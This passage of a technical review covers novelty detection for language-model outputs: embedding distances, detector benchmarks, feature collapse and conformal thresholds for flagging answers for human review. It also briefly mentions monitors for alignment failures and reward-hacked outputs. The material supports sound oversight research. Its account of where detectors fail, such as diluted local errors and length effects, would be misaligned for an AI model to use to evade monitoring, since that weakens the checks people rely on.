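| Concluding sentence only | Familiar | Familiar |
| Whole response, general-purpose encoder, average over tokens | Flagged | Familiar |
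| Whole response, encoder trained to sort proofs by branch of mathematics | Probably familiar | Familiar |
| Whole response, encoder trained to separate valid from invalid proofs | Familiar, if the training proofs varied in style | Flagged, if the training covered such slips |
| Each token separately | Flagged at many tokens | Perhaps flagged where the term is missing |

Only the fifth row gives the reviewer what they want, and it requires labeled invalid proofs. A team that has those could train a classifier to find errors instead.

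Averaging token vectors makes a local mistake hard to detect. If a dropped term moved only one token's vector by 10 units in a 200-token proof, the average would move by only 0.05. An unusual style changes nearly every token's vector, so its effect survives the averaging. Computing a distance for each token avoids this dilution. Another option is to use only the last token's vector, which in most language models can draw on everything before it. But the model uses that vector to predict what comes next, and much the same text follows a finished proof whether or not the proof is sound, so the vector may not reflect the mistake.

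### Prompts, responses and pairs

Scoring only the prompt, as Metzger's novelty index for Pali passages does, gives good and bad answers to the same question the same score. Scoring only the response can leave out the context that makes it strange. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute many safety failures to unusual patterns in either prompts or responses, which is a reason to embed both.

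*PROOD* (Tint, 2025) uses the question "How can I kill a child" as a motivating example. It could come from someone planning violence or from a programmer who wants to stop a child process (a program that another program started). The response usually makes clear which it is.

Tint builds the detector by having the open language model LLaMA 3 write 200 prompts that fit a named category, such as "harmful or illegal", and 200 that don't. The model then answers all of them. Tint concatenates each prompt's embedding with its response's embedding and fits one Gaussian to each group. The score for a new pair is the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. Because someone has to name the category first, PROOD is closer to a classifier trained on two kinds of text than to a pure novelty score.

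Tint simplifies the covariance matrix by keeping only each coordinate's variance and the covariance between matching coordinates of the prompt and response. A small example shows why that covariance is worth keeping. Suppose each embedding is a single number, p for the prompt and r for the response, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Without the covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance is p² + r², so the pairs (1, 1) and (1, −1) both score 2. Now suppose p and r have a correlation of 0.9 in the reference set, because responses normally stay on the subject of the prompt. The squared distance becomes

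(p² − 1.8pr + r²) / 0.19

which is about 1.05 for (1, 1) and 20 for (1, −1). The second pair could be a question about a rash followed by sensible advice about diet. Each half is ordinary, and only the combination is novel.

On a benchmark of harmful requests disguised with junk text, PROOD had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.821 for COOD, a detector that used only the prompts. Tint suggests that the responses helped because they contained no junk. That is plausible, but COOD also used a different scoring rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding responses. Pairing prompts with responses also wouldn't help much with the two proofs, since both address the question.

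### Different problems with similar outputs

Embedding the response works badly when very different problems have similar answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* that 1 + 3 and the integral of x from 1 to 3 both equal 4. In a set of easy arithmetic outputs, they found only 14 distinct tokens among 16,136, whereas 5,000 tokens of translated text included 1,832 distinct ones. They call this crowding of the outputs "pattern collapse".

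Even when the text is a full worked solution rather than a final number, a distance score can fail to detect a change of subject. Wang and colleagues tested this on competition problems from five branches of mathematics, using a separate sentence encoder and Mahalanobis distance. With algebra as the reference set, the AUROC was 0.84 for recognising solutions in counting and probability but only 0.57 for precalculus. With counting and probability as the reference set, it was 0.40 for number theory, worse than guessing.

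One problem is that an encoder can respond more to shared symbols than to shared mathematics. In one reported example, the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so 1 means the same direction) was 0.65 between "2+3+4=?" and "8-0+9=?", which are both simple arithmetic. It was 0.83 between "2+3+4=?" and "x^2\*y^3\*x^4=?", which has the same digits but is algebra.

Their alternative uses the path that an embedding takes through the model's layers. At each layer l they average the output tokens' vectors to get y_l, then compute its squared Mahalanobis distance f(y_l) from the reference answers at that layer. The trajectory volatility score is the average change in this distance from one layer to the next:

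S = (1/L) Σ |f(y_l) − f(y_{l−1})|

Suppose one answer has distances of 10, 12, 11 and 12 at four successive layers, and another has 10, 30, 5 and 12. Both end at 12, so a score from the last layer can't separate them. Their volatility scores are about 1.3 and 17.3.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on simple arithmetic word problems. After roughly the 20th of its 32 layers, the embeddings of familiar problems soon stabilized, while those of unfamiliar problems kept changing. A score based on this volatility had an AUROC of 0.926 when the unfamiliar problems came from other arithmetic collections. The best of five rival methods reached 0.603, and ordinary distance between output embeddings reached 0.445.

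These gains are large, but the reference collection held only 600 problems, and a smoothed version of the score fell to 0.570 on that test. The score's rank correlation with answer correctness was only 0.12 to 0.16 across the settings tested, so it would be a weak guide to the dropped term.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) describes another score based on how a text's representation changes between layers. The score outperformed every method it was compared with when a classifier trained on film reviews received reviews of businesses, but it did poorly when the new texts differed from the training data in meaning. Scores based on other representations also do poorly on some kinds of change.

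### Changes of topic and changes of style

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide a text's features into semantic features, which help predict the label a classifier must assign, and background features, whose distribution does not depend on the label. A shift in semantic features often means a new topic or class, while a shift in background features often means a new style or source.

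What counts as background depends on the task. For a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative, the difference between a film and a book is background, though most readers would call it a change of topic. For a program that sorts news by subject, the topic is the label. A proof reviewer's labels are "valid" and "invalid", so the pebbles and the branch of mathematics are both background.

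Arora and colleagues compared two scores for detecting unfamiliar texts. The first was perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text's tokens on average. They computed it with a small model fine-tuned on the reference set. The second was a classifier's confidence in its chosen label, with low confidence marking a text as unfamiliar. Confidence did better when the unfamiliar texts were news stories from categories missing from the training data, with an AUROC of 0.789 against 0.602 for perplexity. Perplexity did better when the reference set was film reviews and the unfamiliar texts were business reviews, with 0.987 against 0.575 for confidence.

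Perplexity's success on the business reviews would have been of little use to someone looking for mistakes, because the film-review classifier was no less accurate on these unfamiliar texts. It labelled 94.4 per cent of them correctly, compared with 93.8 per cent of film reviews.

Both scores did poorly on small edits that change the meaning, the closest match to the proof with the dropped term. In one test, people had reversed the verdicts of film reviews with as few changes as possible. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.535 and confidence had one of 0.637. In another, the unfamiliar texts were pairs of sentences in which the second repeated the first with one word replaced by its antonym. Perplexity's AUROC was 0.045, so it nearly always ranked these texts as more familiar than the reference examples. Arora and colleagues attribute this to repetition, which language models tend to assign high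 probability to.

Distances between embeddings show the same division between topic and style. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured novelty with embeddings from RoBERTa, before and after fine-tuning the model to classify the reference data. RoBERTa is much smaller than Llama 2, and researchers often use it for classification. In four benchmarks, the new text differed in style or source, and in four others it came from classes missing from training. The table gives the average AUROC.

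| Embedding and distance | Style or source | Missing classes |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, Mahalanobis | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Before fine-tuning, nearest neighbour | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| After fine-tuning, Mahalanobis | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| After fine-tuning, nearest neighbour | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Switching between the two embeddings changed the AUROC by 0.11 to 0.21, while switching between the two distances changed it by less than 0.05. On these benchmarks, a team would have gained more from choosing the better embedding than from choosing the better distance.

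Chen and colleagues propose using both embeddings. Their score, GNOME, takes the Mahalanobis distance in each, subtracts the average distance for held-back reference texts and divides by the standard deviation, so that the embedding with larger distances doesn't dominate. It then averages the two results. A text that is three standard deviations above the average in one embedding and exactly average in the other scores 1.5.

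With a threshold that let 95 per cent of familiar texts through, GNOME missed about 37 per cent of the texts with a new style or source and 36 per cent of those from missing classes. The better single embedding for each kind of change missed 30 and 34 per cent respectively, and the worse one missed 81 and 71 per cent. A team that knows which change to expect would therefore miss slightly fewer texts by using the better embedding alone, but a team that doesn't know can combine the scores to avoid the much higher miss rate of the wrong embedding. The combined score still wouldn't flag the proof with the dropped term, because its subject and style are the usual ones.

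The choice of layer and pooling method also affects which kinds of novelty a detector catches. RoBERTa puts a special token at the start of each text, and classifiers commonly use that token's final vector as a summary. Without fine-tuning the model, Chen and colleagues replaced that vector with an average over all tokens in the first and last layers. The Mahalanobis detector then missed fewer texts from missing classes (48 per cent, down from 71) but more texts with a new style or source (36 per cent, up from 30).

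### Feature collapse

Fine-tuning made new styles harder to detect because training can discard the differences that distinguish new text from familiar text. This loss is feature collapse, though Chen and colleagues describe it as distortion.

A simulation by Arora and colleagues shows the extreme case. Suppose each text has one semantic feature s and one background feature b, and the two classes are centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with equal spread. The best linear classifier computes 2s, so b has no effect on its output. A text at (1, 0) and a text at (1, 50) both get 2, so any novelty score computed from that output is the same for both, even though the second text is far from the training data.

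A neural network has many layers before its classifier, so the loss of information is usually partial. Chen and colleagues tracked this loss while RoBERTa learned to label short film reviews as positive or negative. At intervals they tested whether a simple program could tell from the embedding how long the text was and whether someone had swapped two adjacent words. Neither fact helps much in labelling a review. Accuracy on both tests declined as training continued, and so did the detector's ability to recognise a second collection of much longer film reviews.

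The short reviews averaged 19 tokens and the long ones 230, so counting words would have separated the two collections almost perfectly. The Mahalanobis detector missed 0.01 per cent of the long reviews before fine-tuning and 91 per cent afterwards.

The parallel decline doesn't prove that losing the information caused the failure, so Chen and colleagues also tried to preserve the information. The most effective of their three methods trained the classifier layer first and then adjusted the rest of the network. This cut the share of missed texts from 81 to 60 per cent across the four benchmarks with a new style or source. That supports their explanation, but the share of missed texts rose from 34 to 42 per cent when the texts came from new classes.

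Some collapse is useful. An encoder that discarded style but kept validity would suit the proof reviewer well, and some researchers deliberately compress a reward model's embedding so that reward-hacked outputs stand out. But an encoder trained for a different purpose may discard differences that matter to the reviewer. If the people who trained a reward model mostly compared answers on tone, its embedding may not preserve the difference between a correct dose and a lethal one.

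The form of training also matters. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, a family of open language models, in two ways on the same film reviews. One version gained a classifier layer, and the other learned to write the label as text. Novelty detection held up better in the second. However, they left the longer film reviews out of this test because those served the same task as the training reviews. RoBERTa's embeddings had stopped separating the longer reviews from the shorter ones, so it remains unclear whether learning to write labels would have preserved that difference.

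### The geometry of language-model embeddings

Liu and colleagues mainly asked whether results from small models such as RoBERTa also hold for larger ones. They tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, using the last token's vector as the embedding. Without any fine-tuning, both Mahalanobis distance and cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) had an AUROC of at least 0.99 when the unfamiliar texts came from a different dataset.

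A harder test used customers' requests to a bank, with half the request types as the reference set and the other half as unfamiliar text. Cosine distance had an AUROC of 0.891 with the smallest model and 0.956 with the largest. Storing a model's numbers less precisely can undo some of the benefit of a good embedding. When Liu and colleagues used 8 bits instead of 32 for the smallest model, its AUROC with film reviews as the reference set fell from 0.990 to 0.960.

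The paper concludes that cosine distance works best overall, but its advantage depends on the size of the reference set. In the eight comparisons on banking and travel requests without fine-tuning, cosine and Mahalanobis distance each won four. After fine-tuning on all the available data, they still performed almost equally. With one example per class, cosine distance had AUROCs between 0.905 and 0.991, while Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.5 because there was too little data to estimate a covariance matrix. A team starting a new reference set therefore has good reason to begin with cosine distance.

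Liu and colleagues explain cosine's success by how the embeddings' directions are spread. They computed the average cosine similarity between different sentences in three collections of customer requests. The average was about 0.999 for RoBERTa, an angle of less than 3 degrees, so its embeddings lie in a narrow cone. It was between 0.47 and 0.55 for the smallest LLaMA, an angle of about 60 degrees.

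When embeddings lie in a narrow cone, cosine similarity can hide the differences between them. For example, the invented embeddings (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998 because they share a large first coordinate. Subtracting their mean, (100, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. Mahalanobis distance already subtracts the mean, so the cone affects it much less.

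The explanation fits some of the results. With film reviews as the reference set and no fine-tuning, RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.971 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.919 with cosine distance, whereas LLaMA did equally well with both. But with newsgroup posts as the reference set, cosine distance had an AUROC of 0.998 for both models. A ranking depends only on the order of the distances, which can be right even when the differences are tiny. LLaMA's embeddings also aren't spread evenly, since evenly spread embeddings would have an average similarity near zero. The cone is probably part of the reason for cosine's success, and subtracting the reference mean before measuring angles is a precaution that takes little compute with any encoder.

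### Sparse features as a novelty space

All the representations so far give a reviewer a score without explaining it. The directions that a sparse autoencoder learns, called features, might provide an explanation. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) describes a version that keeps only the k strongest features for each text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses this design because each feature should ideally correspond to a single concept, which would let a person see which concepts were active when the detector flagged something. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues more broadly for using such features to find things that nobody thought to look for.

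The features also allow a more direct novelty score than reconstruction error. A team could record how often each feature is active in the reference set and score a new text by how rare its active features are. If a feature for small physical objects were active in 4 of the 4,000 textbook proofs, it would add log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, to the pebble proof's score. A reviewer who saw "small physical objects" beside the flag could guess within seconds that the novelty was harmless.

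The proof with the dropped term would activate features for algebra, squares and odd numbers, which are all common in the reference set. The missing 4k might not activate any feature, because features mostly represent what a text contains. The proof would stand out only if the language model had represented the step as wrong and the autoencoder had learned a feature for that.

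## How well detectors recognise unfamiliar text

Detectors recognise some kinds of unfamiliar text almost perfectly and others hardly at all. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2026) tested ten detectors with 33 embeddings on 12 datasets. The embeddings came from older models such as BERT, from versions of the open language models LLaMA and Mistral, and from three commercial OpenAI models. Xiao and Fan also compared three ways of pooling the token vectors from the LLaMA and Mistral models. An earlier benchmark, *NLP-ADBench* (2024), covered 19 methods but took its embeddings from only two models.

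Each dataset in Text-ADBench uses texts already sorted into categories. Some categories count as familiar, and the detector learns only from those. It then scores new texts from both the familiar and unfamiliar categories. In one dataset, the familiar texts are abstracts of psychology papers and the unfamiliar ones are abstracts from six other fields. In another, the familiar texts are positive film reviews and the unfamiliar ones are negative reviews.

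The table gives the average AUROC over the 12 datasets for seven of the detectors. The last column uses whichever embedding worked best for each detector on each dataset.

| Detector | What makes a text score high | Average of all embeddings | Best embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (k = 3) | Distance from the third-closest familiar text | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| One-class SVM | Falling outside a boundary fitted to familiar texts | 0.75 | 0.90 |
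| Autoencoder (deep) | Reconstruction error | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Local outlier factor | Having a sparser neighbourhood than its neighbours have | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| DPAD (deep) | Nearest-neighbour distance after a network packs familiar texts together | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Principal components | Reconstruction error | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Deep SVDD (deep) | Distance from the centre of a sphere that a network learns | 0.70 | 0.85 |

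The deep detectors train a neural network on top of the embeddings, but this gave them no clear advantage. Nearest-neighbour distance performed best with the best embedding, while the autoencoder was ahead by about 0.01 when results were averaged across all embeddings. A team with a good embedding can reasonably start with nearest-neighbour distance, which is simpler.

The scores in the last column are optimistic, however, because picking the best of 33 embeddings takes labelled examples of the unfamiliar text, which a team watching for something unexpected doesn't have. Also, five of the 12 datasets come from DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, where the task is to notice a change of subject. Nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.975 and 0.999 on those five and averaged 0.847 on the other seven.

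The film reviews were the hardest dataset. None of the 33 embeddings averaged more than 0.57 across the detectors, because a positive and a negative review of the same film share nearly everything except the verdict. Xiao and Fan also gave language models 100 familiar texts and asked them to score new ones directly. On the film reviews, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model reached 0.73 this way, compared with 0.55 for nearest-neighbour distance on Mistral embeddings. Averaged over all the datasets, however, the direct method scored only 0.56, compared with 0.79 for nearest-neighbour distance. The models were small and date from 2023 and 2024, so a current model might well do better.

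### Rankings that change with the dataset

No detector in Text-ADBench scored highest on every dataset. With the best embeddings, nearest-neighbour distance scored highest on four datasets, the one-class SVM and the local outlier factor on three each, and two other detectors on one each. Some of the margins are tiny, but others would matter to a reviewer. On company emails, the one-class SVM scored 0.992 and nearest-neighbour distance 0.928, but on the abstracts nearest-neighbour distance was ahead, with 0.809 to the SVM's 0.691.

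Tajwar and colleagues found the same instability with images. They compared four methods on 16 pairs of datasets, and no method beat any other on all 16. On one of their toy datasets, nearest-neighbour distance was perfect, but a classifier's confidence had an AUROC of 0 because the unfamiliar points lay far from the boundary between the classes and the classifier gave them very high confidence. The ranking reversed on another toy dataset, where confidence was perfect and nearest-neighbour distance did worse than guessing.

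No method was consistently best even when the methods could use some unfamiliar images for tuning. The Mahalanobis distance then beat ODIN on 11 pairs with all the training data and on six with a tenth of it. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is too broad a problem to have one best method, and they recommend studying narrower settings. A reviewing team would therefore need to test detectors on its own outputs, including a few that people have already judged unfamiliar. It may be able to test only some combinations and estimate the rest, because Xiao and Fan report that on most datasets, two underlying patterns account for over 90 per cent of the table of AUROCs (measured by its singular values).

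Benchmarks disagree partly because of bad labels. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) examined 400 random images from each of several collections that researchers use as unfamiliar examples for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Objects from ImageNet classes appeared in 59.5 per cent of the sampled images from one collection and 57 per cent from another. A "hayfield", for example, counted as unfamiliar although "hay" is an ImageNet class. A better model that recognises the hay and treats the photograph as familiar is therefore marked wrong. When they removed the mislabelled images, the measured error rate of some detectors fell by more than half.

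In text collections, too, the familiar and unfamiliar categories can overlap. One Text-ADBench dataset treats "for sale" posts as unfamiliar and posts about computer hardware as familiar, so a post advertising a hard disk for sale belongs to both.

### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these methods have a more basic problem than unstable rankings. A distance score measures how far an input's embedding lies from the embeddings seen in training, and classifier confidence measures how strongly a model favours one label over the others. Neither measures the probability that the input came from a different source. Most of the paper's tests use image classifiers, so its reasoning is more relevant to text than its numerical results are.

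Their first argument against distance is that a classifier may not learn the features needed to recognise unfamiliar inputs. They trained one to tell cats, trucks and aeroplanes apart, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy. Training did not require it to learn what separates cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.537. This is another example of feature collapse, which changing the distance formula cannot fix.

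Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar photographs to measure the loss in larger models. They treat the classifier's remaining error as error that no distance score could remove. That is a little strong, since a nonlinear classifier might have separated some of the photographs that the linear one got wrong.

Even when the embedding preserves the difference, the detector has no information about which directions show it. Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar photographs to pick the most informative directions, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. But directions picked for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others. Relative Mahalanobis distance is supposed to remove uninformative directions without using unfamiliar photographs. On vision transformers, the stronger of the two types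 of image model in that test, it improved detection negligibly or made it slightly worse.

A classifier can have low confidence on familiar inputs and high confidence on unfamiliar ones. For example, its confidence may be low on a familiar photograph of a cluttered desk because it could name any of several objects. Across 14 models and three collections of unfamiliar photographs, a confidence threshold that passed 95 per cent of familiar photographs also passed 66.5 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

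In one example, Li and colleagues report that confidence did about as well as chance on photographs labelled "striped". Bitterwolf and colleagues had already noted that these photographs often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so some of the confidence was probably justified, which makes the example weaker evidence.

The only test on text used BART, a language model trained in this case to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the same kind of threshold, about 95 per cent of sentence pairs based on image captions and 83 to 88 per cent of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia were classified as familiar. A reviewer might not mind missing the caption pairs, since they set the same task as the training data. Missing the Wikipedia pairs is harder to justify because they set a different task.

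Li and colleagues then tried the usual remedies and found that larger models helped slowly. On their hardest collection, the embeddings of the largest model, pretrained on internet-scale data, still left an error of over 5 per cent, which they attribute to familiar and unfamiliar inputs having indistinguishable features. The best detector's error was well above that minimum.

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on images chosen to be unfamiliar. It improved detection on most collections but not on handwritten digits, and the classifier's accuracy on altered or restyled versions of familiar objects dropped by over 10 per cent. Adding an "other" class worked only for things that resembled the examples in it. A model trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", identified bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did badly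 on hamsters and mice.

The mathematics explains why there is no general remedy. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an embedding z is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

p(z | unfamiliar) / p(z | familiar)

and the reference set supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single coordinate. Familiar examples have a mean of 0, unfamiliar ones have a mean of 2, and both have a variance of 1. A perfect model of the familiar examples flags whatever is far from 0 on either side, which works out to an AUROC of about 0.86. A wildly wrong model that places the familiar mean far below zero simply ranks examples from low to high and gets 0.92. The perfect model does worse because it flags values near −2, which are rare among familiar examples but rarer still among unfamiliar ones.

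Distance can still be a useful proxy without being exact, and the encyclopedia entries show that it is a good proxy for a change of subject. Li and colleagues themselves say that broad pretraining generally improves detection, and the embeddings in Text-ADBench come from general-purpose models, which have probably learned far more distinctions than a three-class image classifier. The objection about lost features is therefore weaker for these embeddings, but the objection about irrelevant directions still applies. Nearest-neighbour distance gained 0.13 when Xiao and Fan could use the unfamiliar texts to choose the embedding, which is roughly how much performance is lost by not knowing what to look for.

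### What changes when a language model wrote the text

Researchers have tested detectors on models that summarise and translate, but the texts in Text-ADBench all come from ordinary classification datasets. A reviewer ranks model outputs, which differ from those texts in at least two ways.

A language model's pretraining data is vast and often secret, so reviewers can't tell what the model has already seen. Prior exposure to the test material can also inflate a detector's scores. Li and colleagues compared 54 image models and found that detection was sharply better among those whose pretraining data included the larger collection that the "unfamiliar" photographs came from. The newsgroup posts and news stories in text benchmarks have been public for decades, and language models have very likely trained on many of them, so detectors may do worse on subjects that really are new.

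The other difference is that the outputs are the model's own samples. A model picks words it considers probable, so its likelihood for its own answer tends to be high even when the answer is strange or wrong. It also writes about unusual subjects in its usual style. If the reference set consists of human writing, that style may make every output look unfamiliar. Earlier outputs from the same model make a better comparison because they share its style, so style has little effect on the score. This holds until the developer updates the model and its style changes.

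### Length and format

A novelty score can depend more on an answer's length than on its content. Suppose an answer's embedding is the average of its token vectors, which vary independently with variance σ². The average over T tokens has variance σ²/T. If the reference answers have 100 tokens each, an ordinary four-token answer will have a squared Mahalanobis distance about 25 times the usual one. Real tokens aren't independent, so the true factor will differ, but very short answers may still take up many of the top places in the review queue.

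Format can have the same effect, because a table, a bulleted list or a block of code changes many tokens at once. If a product team asks the model to start using headings, the whole day's output may look novel.

A simple check is to rank the outputs by word count alone and compute the AUROC. If the result is close to the detector's AUROC, the detector may be measuring little besides length. Comparing each answer with reference answers of similar length and format corrects for this, but it leaves fewer reference answers for each comparison, which limits how strict a threshold can be.

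### Setting a threshold with conformal p-values

The earlier method of counting how many held-back reference answers score at least as high as a new one needs only a small correction to give an exact guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the corrected version. For n held-back answers, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of held-back answers that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

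Suppose the health service holds back 99 familiar answers and two of them score at least as high as a new answer. Then p = 3/100 = 0.03, and a service that flags every answer with p at or below 0.05 will flag it. If the new answer is in fact familiar, it is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5 per cent chance of being in the top five and getting flagged. This guarantee holds even when the score is useless, but a useless score catches few unfamiliar answers.

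The detector must be fitted without the held-back answers. With nearest-neighbour distance, for instance, each reference answer is at distance zero from itself, so scoring the reference set against itself would make every new answer look strange by comparison.

The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of answers that the service might have held back, so the real false-alarm rate with any one set can be higher than the threshold. With 100 held-back answers and a threshold of 10 per cent, the formula that Bates and colleagues use implies that about one team in 18 has a real false-alarm rate above 15 per cent. With 1,600, even a rate above 12 per cent is very unlikely. Bates and colleagues also give a stricter p-value that is valid for a chosen share of teams, such as 90 per cent. With 1,000 held-back answers, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

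For a service with 10,000 answers a day, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate still means flagging up to about 500 familiar answers, which could easily outnumber the unfamiliar ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of familiar answers among those flagged to a chosen level α. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the answers with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this works with conformal p-values, again on average.

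The procedure needs a large held-back set, though. With 1,000 held-back answers, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001. If the service aims to limit familiar answers to 10 per cent of the day's flags, the procedure will flag either at least 100 answers or none, so it would miss five bizarre answers on an otherwise normal day.

Fisher's method, a standard way to combine many p-values into one test, can be used to check whether anything at all has changed today. It assumes that the p-values are independent, but these aren't, because they all depend on the same held-back answers. If those happen to score low, all of today's answers look strange together. Bates and colleagues calculate that with three times as many new answers as held-back ones, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent becomes 20.5 per cent in large samples. They provide a correction.

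### Contaminated and outdated reference sets

The test assumes that the held-back answers are familiar. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that a few unfamiliar answers in the set usually make the test flag too few new answers. In the example with 99 held-back answers, suppose five low-scoring ones are replaced by unfamiliar answers that score higher than the new answer. The new answer's p-value then rises from 0.03 to 0.08, and the service no longer flags it. False alarms don't increase unless the detector is so poor that unfamiliar answers tend to score lower than familiar ones.

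Deleting the highest-scoring answers from the held-back set to remove unfamiliar ones can raise the false-alarm rate. If the set was clean, the deleted answers are ordinary ones that happened to score high. Deleting the top five of 99 clean answers, for example, raises the real false-alarm rate at the 0.05 threshold from 5 to 9 per cent. Bashari and colleagues recommend having people read a small number of the highest-scoring answers, such as 50, and deleting only those they confirm are unfamiliar. In their experiments, this recovered much of the lost detection without raising false alarms too much.

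Reviewing answers by novelty can also bias the threshold. Experts read these answers because they scored high, so they are not a random sample of familiar answers, even if all of them prove harmless. A service that uses them to set its threshold will set it too high. It should hold back a random sample for this purpose instead.

An outdated set causes the opposite problem. *ConfHit* (2026), which applies these p-values to generative design, explains that they depend on the held-back and new examples being exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Suppose the health service starts taking questions about vaccines, and 20 per cent of its ordinary answers now score above the old 5 per cent threshold. It will flag about 2,000 familiar answers a day instead of 500, and the formula will not detect the change.

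Statisticians have developed weighted versions for cases where only the mix of inputs has changed. If vaccine questions rise from 1 to 10 per cent of the total, each held-back vaccine answer counts ten times as much as before. The service has to estimate the weights, and they can't help if the held-back set contains no vaccine answers. In that case the service needs a new random sample that people have checked.

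## Whether unfamiliar outputs are more often wrong

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested novelty scores in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. The best scores identified text from a new source almost perfectly. They predicted the quality of a language model's outputs fairly well across a mixture of sources, but hardly at all within the source most like the model's training data.

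### A summariser trained on BBC news

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS, a language model designed for summarising, on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. They then had it summarise articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, articles from 38 major news publications, and three kinds of non-news text (Reddit stories, forum discussions and chat conversations).

PEGASUS has an encoder, which reads the article, and a decoder, which writes the summary. The team averaged the token vectors in the last layer of each to get one embedding for the input and one for the output. They then computed a relative Mahalanobis distance for each embedding, adapting the method Ren had proposed for classifiers a year earlier.

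For the output score, the reference set was human-written summaries from the training data, and the background was summaries PEGASUS wrote of ordinary web pages. Many of those were probably bad, since the model had learned to summarise only news. A high score therefore means that a summary looks less like a person's work and more like the model's work on material it hadn't learned to summarise. Nobody labelled any summary as good or bad, but this choice of background makes the score partly a measure of quality.

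The output score distinguished summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles from summaries of BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.958, and did at least as well on the other four sources. Perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.424 on the same task, so it ranked the CNN and Daily Mail summaries as slightly more familiar than the BBC ones. Some of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries were useless. A common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", and the raters gave two such summaries the lowest possible mark.

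### Good sources, bad sources and the outputs within them

Ren and colleagues found that summaries were worse for sources that were less like the training data. They paid crowd workers to rate 100 summaries from each of four sources on a scale of 1 to 5, and used the median of three ratings for each summary. The average score was 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN and the Daily Mail, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chats.

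They then compared the novelty scores with the ratings using Kendall's rank correlation. Across all pairs of summaries, this is the share in which the more novel summary has the worse rating minus the share in which it has the better rating. A result of 1 means that ordering the summaries from least to most novel also orders them from best to worst, and 0 means that novelty doesn't help rank them.

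The output score's correlation with poor quality was 0.385 over all 400 summaries, but only 0.053 over the 100 summaries of BBC articles. The BBC figure is indistinguishable from zero, because 100 summaries would typically show a correlation of about 0.07, positive or negative, by chance even if the score and quality were unrelated.

Both numbers can be true of the same score. Suppose a model summarises four news articles and four chats, and someone marks each summary out of 100.

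| | News 1 | News 2 | News 3 | News 4 | Chat 1 | Chat 2 | Chat 3 | Chat 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Quality | 80 | 65 | 85 | 70 | 40 | 25 | 45 | 30 |

The eight summaries, four of news and four of chats, form 28 pairs. In the 16 pairs that match a news summary with a chat summary, the chat summary is always more novel and worse. In the other 12, both summaries come from the same source, and the more novel one is worse in six pairs and better in six. The correlation between novelty and poor quality is therefore (22 − 6) / 28, or 0.57, over all eight summaries, but 0 within the news summaries and 0 within the chat summaries. The score helps a reviewer who can read only four summaries choose the four chat summaries, which are the worst, but it doesn't help a reviewer whose model only summarises news.

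About three quarters of the pairs among the 400 rated summaries also come from two different sources, so the 0.385 mostly measures how well the score separates the sources. A team that already knows where its outputs come from can read 30 from each source and find the bad sources without computing any distances. The score is more useful when nobody has recorded the source, or when a new kind of request arrives unnoticed.

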